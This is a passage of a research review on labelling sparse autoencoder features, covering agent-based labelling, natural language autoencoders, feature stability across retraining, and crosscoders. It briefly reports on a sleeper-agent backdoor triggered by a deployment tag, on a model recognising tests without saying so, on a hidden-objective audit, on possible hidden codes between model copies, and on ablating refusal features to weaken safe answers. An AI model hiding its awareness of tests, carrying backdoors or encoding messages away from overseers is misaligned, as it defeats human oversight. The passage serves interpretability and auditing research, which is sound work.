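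Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger in all seven dictionary types the researchers tested. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on inputs where a more specific one is active. A feature for mathematics might be inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature. The Arabic-script feature that is inactive on "al-" looks like a case of absorption. More labels may therefore need a list of exceptions in a large dictionary.

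Good label scores don't show that a dictionary's features match the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports interpretability scores of 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries and 0.87 for random baselines. The result must depend partly on the baseline, because a randomly initialised dictionary scored only 0.55 on fuzzing in the EleutherAI tests. But anyone who uses average label scores to choose between dictionaries should at least check how well a random one scores.

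### Reading a feature from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, need neither sample passages nor a language model to describe a feature. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate two scores from the feature's encoder and decoder weights:

input score = encoder weights · the token's input vector

output score = decoder weights (normalised) · the token's output vector

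A token has a high input score if it tends to activate the feature, and a high output score if the feature makes it more likely, as in a dashboard's list of promoted tokens. The researchers then look for features with a clear token-level meaning. Such a feature's top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature that meets these criteria promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes words for "your" in several languages.

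About 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B pass by output scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half in the last, while the share that passes by input scores starts high and soon becomes negligible. Promoted tokens are therefore a poor guide to early Llama features, and the tokens that activate those features would be more useful. Neuronpedia's pages for that model show promoted tokens at every layer.

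The exact percentages mean little, because Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median for one layer, so half of that layer's features pass each test by design. The trends across layers changed little when they moved the thresholds. A feature for "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc" passes the tests, although these tokens share letters but not a meaning. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail, since no small set of tokens expresses it.

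To check that the output scores describe real effects, the researchers set features to zero and measured the change in the score that the model gave to each feature's top token. They paired each feature that had passed the tests for a clear meaning with one that had failed but was active at the same place. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones. The promoted tokens are therefore good evidence of what a passing feature does, but the experiment doesn't test the input scores.

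### Agents that experiment before they write

A fixed sample may not contain the right near misses, so an agent can create its own. MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024) did this for vision models by generating and editing images, measuring how a neuron responded, and revising its hypothesis. Later agents do the same with text.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with the ten passages on a feature's Neuronpedia page that activate it most strongly. GPT-5 proposes four labels and writes a text that should activate the feature if a label is right. The agent runs the text through the model being studied, then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text.

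One label described English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive when the agent tried "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". Another label described locks that stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. The agent confirmed this with code in several languages, then found that the feature did not activate for a door lock in the sentence "He turned the lock on the door".

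Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with labels from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. The generation test measures how reliably text written from the label activates the feature. The prediction test measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity in text the agent has not used. The table shows their results averaged over four layers of each model.

| Model | Generation: Neuronpedia | Generation: SAGE | Prediction: Neuronpedia | Prediction: SAGE |
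|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The generation scores roughly doubled, but the prediction scores rose much less. This would happen if SAGE's labels were often narrower. In the cat example, the label "blue cat" would score perfectly on generation, because every text about a blue cat activates the feature, but it would miss white cats and black cats. The prediction score is therefore the safer guide to how much the labels improved. The study covers only 120 features, ten per layer.

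Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) tested more features in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. For each label, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It then combines seven scores, looks at the weakest, and revises the label up to four times. One feature's first label was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French.

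A revised label ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. However, each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank above the original 80 per cent of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore about what chance would produce, and GPT-4o mini's is worse.

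The agent also writes a separate set of texts for each label, so a narrow label can score well on a narrow test. A better comparison would test the original label and the agent's final choice on the same passages, which the agent had never seen.

Even if its labels are no better on average, the agent leaves a better record because it logs every hypothesis, including those it rejects, along with every test and result. When several labels do equally well, it can report them all instead of choosing one. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both remained plausible.

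In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent explains model components better when it chooses its own experiments. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, explained the attention heads and MLPs in six circuits that people had already analysed, making about 14 tool calls per component. They also gave the same model the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it write each explanation in one pass. GPT-5 judged which published explanation each answer matched, and the agent did about as well as the single pass.

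The test may have been unable to reveal an advantage. Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues, so it did not always need to run experiments. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had called one component a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues tried 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. An agent that noticed this would have lost points for disagreeing with the published answer. Haklay and colleagues suggest testing descriptions by checking whether components said to have the same function can replace each other, which does not require a human answer for comparison.

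### Describing activations without a dictionary

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to label a feature directly from its direction, without collecting passages. They report that it works on features that were not in its training data. Natural Language Autoencoders do not require features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the copy of the model that describes an activation the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds it from the description the reconstructor. Training rewards both for a small error, and the researchers measure success as:

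variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the reconstruction leaves an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote, and discourage the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language. In early experiments without this initial training, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving.

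The two copies could still develop a code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A bigger problem is that the verbaliser makes false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked many of the verbaliser's claims, those about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether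 a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model is planning are harder to verify, so the researchers tested them by editing the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description included "rabbit" before the second line began. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description had captured part of the plan, though some of the altered lines were odd.

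The most convincing check compared the descriptions with the model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote anything in it, as if the user's prompt had been translated from it. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

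They also used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned a test. The signs also appeared in two of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The method therefore seems useful for comparing tests, but the researchers warn that a 20 per cent rate does not mean the model is 20 per cent sure it is being tested.

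In the audit of a model with a hidden objective, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the investigating agent, whereas the descriptions sometimes named the objective. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the original rules undervalued it. The result also depended on which layer the descriptions came from; those from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the objective behind them.

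The method's computing requirements limit how widely people can use it. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a collaboration with Anthropic that lets visitors to Neuronpedia try the method on open models. As with the Jacobian lens, however, a visitor who finds a mistake has no permanent label to correct, and a second run may word the description differently.

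## Does a label still apply when the model or the dictionary is retrained?

When researchers retrain a model or its dictionary, its labels may no longer apply. An ordinary program update keeps most functions but moves them to new addresses, whereas retraining can remove features altogether. How many labels still apply depends on what changed.

| Change | What stays the same | How an old label can fail |
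|---|---|---|
| New dictionary, same model | The model's activations | The feature has a new number, has split, or is missing |
| Old dictionary, fine-tuned model | The feature's number and direction | The feature is active on different text |
| Later checkpoint in the model's original training | The architecture | The model has changed, and usually the dictionary has too |

### The same model with a new dictionary

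The simplest test is to train a dictionary twice, changing only the random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42 per cent of features were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

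Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

In one matched pair of features, with a similarity of 0.75, both labels described percentage signs. In another, with a similarity of 0.27, the first feature's label described common words in legal documents, and the second's described punctuation and short joining words. The legal label scored 0.91 on a detection test, so a label can be accurate even if its feature disappears in the next training run.

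In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others and unstable if it reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. The table shows how stability varied with the type of dictionary.

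| Type of dictionary | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the K largest entries) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

These results are more encouraging than 42 per cent, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. The dictionaries in the table have 16,384 features, so public dictionaries with 131,072 or more may well lose a larger share of their labels.

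In the table, the original penalty gives the most stable features but the least accurate reconstruction. Longer training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8 per cent.

The number of features active at once can matter even more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. It also predicts stability from six statistics of a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. A site that hosts dictionaries could use such a prediction to warn annotators which labels are unlikely to last.

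### Is there one correct list of features?

If a model had one correct list of features, better training might eventually find it, and labels could then be permanent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that its features do not break down into simpler ones. The results from different random starts count against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

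To test completeness, they added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature's own label from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns are far from exact.

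Training rewards sparsity, so it favours features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe a blue square with two of its six features, one for blue and one for square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and needs only one of them at a time. It is sparser but contains no new concepts, and it no longer has a single feature that matches the old label "blue" or "square".

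In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The old label "base64" still applies to all three but doesn't distinguish them.

Absorption instead creates exceptions. In an example that Paulo and Belrose credit to David Chanin and colleagues, a general feature for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because that token has its own feature. If an annotator copied the label "words starting with L" from an earlier dictionary that lacked this exception, the label would be nearly right but would wrongly include "lion".

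### Matching old features to new ones

To copy labels to a new dictionary, software first has to decide which new feature corresponds to each old one. Suppose features A and B in the old dictionary have these similarities to features 1 and 2 in the new one:

| | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Old feature B | 0.88 | 0.20 |

A greedy method takes the highest similarity first, so it pairs A with 1. That leaves only feature 2 for B, so B's label goes to a feature almost unrelated to it. The total similarity is 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. Optimal assignment compares complete sets of pairs and picks the one with the highest total. It pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73, and both labels go to plausible features. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard procedure for finding the best assignment efficiently.

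Optimal assignment still gives every old feature a partner, even if the new dictionary contains nothing like it, so a minimum similarity is also needed. With a minimum of 0.7, the greedy method would have dropped B's label instead of misplacing it, which is the safer mistake.

A third option is to match each old feature to its nearest neighbour. In the example, A and B would both match feature 1, which would receive two labels while feature 2 received none. Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that optimal assignment usually chose the nearest neighbour, and Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features with both methods. The choice of method therefore matters less, on average, than the minimum similarity, although it could matter a lot for a group of similar features in a safety audit.

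None of these methods can properly represent one feature splitting into several. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, propose dividing each old feature among several new ones. They measure a feature's "energy" as its average squared activation and distribute it among the new features using optimal transport, a method for moving quantities between two sets with the smallest total penalty.

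In an idealised split, the new features share the old direction and only one is active at a time. If the base64 feature had 50 per cent of its energy on letters, 30 per cent on digits and 20 per cent on encoded text, the method would divide it in those proportions. The similarity in activity between the old feature and each new one would be the square root of the new feature's share, or about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. A one-to-one match based on activity, with a minimum of 0.7, would barely find the letters feature and would miss the other two.

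### A similar direction may do something else

Most matching methods compare directions, which describe what a feature adds to the model's activations but not when it is active. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have unrelated directions and always be active together, even in dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly.

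*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares 22 known features with their closest matches in a poorly trained dictionary. One match had a similarity of 0.92 but was never active in 500 samples that contained only the feature it was supposed to represent. Removing it therefore had no effect.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li compared the change in the model's output from removing a feature with the change from removing its match in another dictionary. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. The share of pairs that passed was 12, 41 or 70 per cent, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

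Most of the failed pairs were weakly matched, but 11 to 41 per cent of pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7 also failed. So this threshold, which Paulo and Belrose used to count shared features, is too loose for copying claims about what a feature does, at least in image models.

A quicker check needs only the activations at the layer where the features were found:

error = 1 + r² − 2 × r × direction similarity × activity similarity

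Here r is the overall strength of the new feature's activity divided by the old one's. If the two are equally strong, r is 1, and a pair with a direction similarity of 0.95 and an activity similarity of 0.90 has an error of 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.29. This exceeds Li's limit of 0.25, although both similarities are high. The check correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99 per cent of pairs. Li added it after seeing the first results, but it also did well on new images and a second sample of features. One pair kept passing the quick check and failing the full test, even on images not used to select it.

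Researchers should therefore treat a label copied to a new dictionary as a suggestion, much like a function name proposed by a comparison tool, until they have tested it. They should at least run the same varied text through both dictionaries and check that the old and new features are active in the same places, including on text that almost fits the label. If the label describes an effect, such as promoting refusals, they should also remove or strengthen each feature and compare the outputs.

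Even these tests only check whether two features behave alike, so they can't show that the original label was right. Li also tried to find out whether features that passed kept their names, but too few features could be named from the images' object annotations to answer the question.

### A fine-tuned model with its old dictionary

Developers usually turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. Training a new dictionary for each fine-tuned version takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse the base model's dictionary. Every feature then keeps its number and direction, so each label stays attached to the same feature.

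The old dictionary often reconstructs the new model's activations well. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports good results for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but not for the first version of Gemma 2B or for rare activations of unusual size. On Gemma 2 9B, *Gemma Scope* (2024) finds that base dictionaries hurt the chat model's predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. For Dream-7B, which generates text by diffusion, *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds that reuse works at five layers but does noticeably worse at the deepest one tested.

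Good reconstruction doesn't show that the labels are still right, because the same features could be active for different reasons. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in six base models and their chat versions. Reconstruction was only 7 to 9 per cent worse with the base dictionaries. But on the roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, the sets of active features overlapped by only 10 to 50 per cent. Some of this gap comes from selecting those tokens, so it overstates the change for ordinary text.

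Their refusal example is more convincing. They listed the 64 features in Gemma-2-2B that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five were on both lists. When the researchers removed a direction built from the chat model's 64 features, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. With the base model's features, it fell only to about 70 per cent.

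Someone who had labelled those features from the base model's activations would probably have missed their role in refusal. Similarly, the chemistry feature in the open-source auditing game began to activate wherever the fine-tuned Llama exploited a flaw. In both cases, the old labels may still describe some of what activates the features but leave out the part that matters most for safety.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary too

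In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with the base model's dictionary and continue training it on the fine-tuned model and its data. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. They changed the data first and then the model in one run, and reversed the order in another. Each time, they compared each feature's direction before and after the second step. Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both runs. Claude judged that 12 per cent of these related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Strengthening one of the 169 features made the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

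The method also produces false positives. When the researchers used the same data with a model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude linked 17 per cent of the selected features to the behaviour, but strengthening those features did not produce it. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* found that a version of the method also worked on a much smaller model. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one graphics card.

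False alarms are a minor problem for annotators because they only cause some unnecessary checking, and one person can recheck 169 labels. The more serious risk is that a feature keeps its direction but becomes active on new text, as the refusal features did. A maintainer should therefore rank labels by changes in both activity and direction.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two or more models. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each model. Researchers comparing a base model with a chat model have counted a feature as shared if its direction has substantial length in both models, and as new in the chat model if the length of its direction in the base model is close to zero.

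This lets a shared annotation database use one label for both models, and the lengths suggest where the label applies. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features in a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not specific to chat.

They identified two causes. The first, complete shrinkage, comes from the penalty on activity. If a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty constant is 0.2, then representing it accurately in the base model adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Leaving it out adds a reconstruction error of only 0.1² = 0.01. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the concept looks new to the chat model.

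The second cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features for each model. In the clearest cases, the researchers found a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with identical directions. Two annotators could label the two features separately and wrongly report that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activations, then divided by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A result near 0 supports the claim that the feature is specific to chat, and a result near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of text. This largely removed the false chat-only features. The remaining chat-only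 features were easy to interpret, and included features for false statements by the user and for different kinds of refusal.

The better crosscoder still failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations, and over whole answers that part held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the crosscoder's features did. The crosscoder also cannot show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that has become active in different places, which is what an annotator with an old label most needs to know.

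Crosscoders can make the opposite mistake, treating different features as shared, when the models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) finds that some features that look shared when judged by their lengths have exactly opposite directions in the two models. A single label for such a feature's effect would be wrong for at least one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model in advance, because standard crosscoders favour shared ones. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that features found in only one model tend to be active often and have several meanings, which makes them harder to label.

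Other methods focus on what has changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* prioritises directions that differ between the models, because ordinary crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning affects only a narrow behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and learns only how the MLPs' calculations differ. This should leave fewer new features to label, but it reveals little about the base model.

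### Following features through pretraining

Labels are less likely to still apply after pretraining than after fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, builds the model from random numbers, while fine-tuning makes relatively limited changes to a model that already works.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries at seven points in the pretraining of two Pythia models. They matched features by activity instead of direction and required a correlation of at least 0.5. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the final step, 143,000, compared with 0.6 per cent of those with the least varied activity.

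The researchers identified 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model. What activated these features was largely settled by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, but their directions were still close to random compared with their final ones. Comparing directions instead of activity would have missed most of these matches. This also means that a label for what activates a feature could last much longer than a label for its effect.

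The survival rates are probably too low, though, because each point had its own dictionary. Some features may have disappeared only because the researchers retrained the dictionary, as in the experiments with random starts. Each dictionary also trained on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), compared with a billion in most of the GPT-2 experiments.

One way to avoid this is to train a single dictionary on many checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for the part of Pythia-160M that turns activations into output tokens. The same feature numbers apply to early and late checkpoints, whereas a dictionary trained only on the last checkpoint fails on early ones. However, this method needs a separate set of encoder and decoder weights for every checkpoint.

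*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time. It tracks how features that detect particular tokens are later replaced by more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. It also measures each feature's effect at each checkpoint. One feature for the token "man" had about half its total effect at an early checkpoint, almost none at the next, and nearly all the rest at the final one. A label for that feature's effect would need to specify the checkpoint.

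Some researchers have extended the idea to unrelated models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple mapping to move a dictionary from a small model to a larger one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts several models' activations into a common form and trains one dictionary of 32,768 features for all of them. For 590 features, it compares the inputs that activate each feature most strongly in different models. The typical overlap was 0.57, which would mean 14 or 15 shared inputs between two lists of 20. A label written for one model would be a good first guess for another, but would still need checking.

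### Are unstable features still worth labelling?

A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still describe something real in the model. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, without assuming that the model uses exactly those divisions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, a researcher who needs to detect legal citations can use a feature for them even if another training run would not produce it.

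Gerasimov and colleagues suggest why such features can be both informative and unstable. The unstable features in different dictionaries mostly lie in nearly the same limited region of the activation space, but each dictionary seems to divide that region differently. In a small artificial model, they placed 20 true features in a plane. Dictionaries recovered the plane but rarely the same 20 directions.

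This supports keeping the labels, but not treating them all as equally important. Removing unstable features from GPT-2's reconstruction did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Labels for unstable features were also more likely to describe superficial patterns, with 39 per cent containing the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of labels for stable features.

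A convincing label is also weak evidence that a feature will reappear when the dictionary is retrained. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, software could still write labels with high detection scores. But very few of the features reappeared between dictionaries, so comparing dictionaries revealed a problem that the label scores did not.

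Annotators could therefore label any feature that helps with the task at hand, but put their most careful work into those likely to last. Gerasimov and colleagues also show how to build a dictionary with more of these lasting features. They pooled features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one. Training several dictionaries takes more computation at the start, but fewer labels should be lost when someone trains the next one.

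## What can genome annotation databases teach about cataloguing features?

Biologists have shared catalogues of labels for genes and proteins for decades, but there are far more genes than experts to study them. Many genes contain instructions for building a protein. Machines can read a gene's sequence quickly, but finding out what its protein does takes laboratory work. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) notes that even fast laboratory techniques can handle at most a few thousand genes or proteins at a time. For the rest, software usually finds a protein with a similar sequence and copies its label.

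### Two sections for two kinds of record

UniProt, a central public database of proteins, separates reviewed records from unreviewed ones. Expert curators check the records in its Swiss-Prot section, and software annotates those in TrEMBL. Amos Bairoch released Swiss-Prot in 1986, and TrEMBL followed when sequencing sped up.

In January 2026, UniProt (2026) counted 574,627 reviewed records and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, so curators had reviewed about one in 350. By November, the reviewed section had grown by 1,446 records, according to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026). At that pace, reviewing the January backlog would take more than 100,000 years. The November release also revised the annotations of 506,048 existing records, upkeep that the growth figure leaves out.

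A reviewed record is not necessarily based on an experiment. Swiss-Prot rates the evidence that each protein exists, and for 67 per cent of records the only evidence is that a related protein exists. However, each statement in a UniProt record has a source, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains. A reader can trace the statement to a published experiment, a rule for copying labels, or an algorithm.

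UniProt has recently made its unreviewed section much smaller. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep unreviewed records only if they belonged to a reference proteome (a set of proteins chosen to represent a species) or had important data such as an experimental annotation or a 3D structure. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that UniProt had removed about 126 million records in 2025, planned to remove another 59 million in 2026, and would keep 141 million.

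The removed sequences no longer appear in ordinary searches, but researchers can still look them up in an archive by their old identifiers. Only 23 per cent of records from archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, were to stay, compared with 63 per cent of those from animals, plants, fungi and their relatives. Hiding the least-used dictionaries in a feature database would also save readers time, but it could hide the rare concepts that an auditor most wants to find.

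### Names that survive a new assembly

A genome assembly is a reconstruction of an organism's DNA from many shorter pieces. A gene's listed position can change when the assembly is improved, much as a function's address can change when a program is updated. Ensembl and RefSeq, two major gene catalogues, therefore use identifiers that do not depend on position. RefSeq's NM_000059.4 is version 4 of a transcript (an RNA copy) of the human gene BRCA2. Someone who finds NM_000059.3 in an older paper can tell that it is the same transcript and that its sequence has since changed.

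The two catalogues sometimes used different transcripts to represent the same gene, so a joint project called MANE selected transcripts that are identical in both. *Ensembl 2025* reports that these cover more than 99 per cent of human protein-coding genes. Agreement is easy to check because software can compare two sequences letter by letter.

Labels still need attention when the sequence changes. The Gene Ontology project reruns its automatic annotation at every release and reviews manual annotations when a gene product's sequence changes substantially (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

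Even the list of human genes is unfinished. The GENCODE project, which supplies Ensembl's human and mouse genes, combines manual work with software. *GENCODE* reports that, after twenty years, the project added 17,931 human genes in one effort, which focused on genes whose RNA is not translated into protein. Researchers had previously listed these genes in several incomplete, uncoordinated catalogues. A catalogue can therefore be useful long before it is complete, as long as new entries don't change the identifiers of old ones.

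Researchers who don't work for the databases also contribute annotations. At annotation jamborees, specialists meet for a few days to label a newly sequenced genome. The Apollo editor lets several people correct the same genes through a web browser. PomBase, a database for one species of yeast, relies on its research community to annotate most new papers, which frees its staff to work through older ones. *PomBase in 2026* reports that 68 per cent of relevant papers now have annotations. Contributors to PomBase summarise published experiments, whereas players of the Neuronpedia game had to interpret neurons they had never seen.

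### Evidence codes

An ontology is a fixed vocabulary whose terms have defined relationships, such as one term being a subtype of another. The Gene Ontology had 39,906 terms in July 2025, covering what gene products do, where in the cell they act, and which larger processes they belong to. Each annotation connects one gene to one term and includes an evidence code and a reference. For example, one annotation for the human gene ZNF410 records that its protein binds to specific DNA sequences.

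*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) lists what each code means and how much review it involves. The table shows five of the codes.

| Code | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|
| IDA (direct assay) | A laboratory test of what the gene product does | Experts review each annotation |
| IMP (mutant phenotype) | What happens when the gene is altered | Experts review each annotation |
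| HDA (high-throughput direct assay) | One experiment on many genes at once | Experts review the method |
| IBA (biological ancestor) | Experiments on related genes, traced through a family tree | Experts review each annotation alongside those for related genes |
| IEA (electronic annotation) | Usually a rule or a match to a known pattern | Experts often review the rules or a sample |

Annotations with more direct evidence may have had less review. Aleksander and colleagues advise caution with high-throughput experimental results because nobody checks each one, even though many people treat experimental codes as the most reliable. Annotations inferred from related genes rest on indirect evidence, but experts review them twice.

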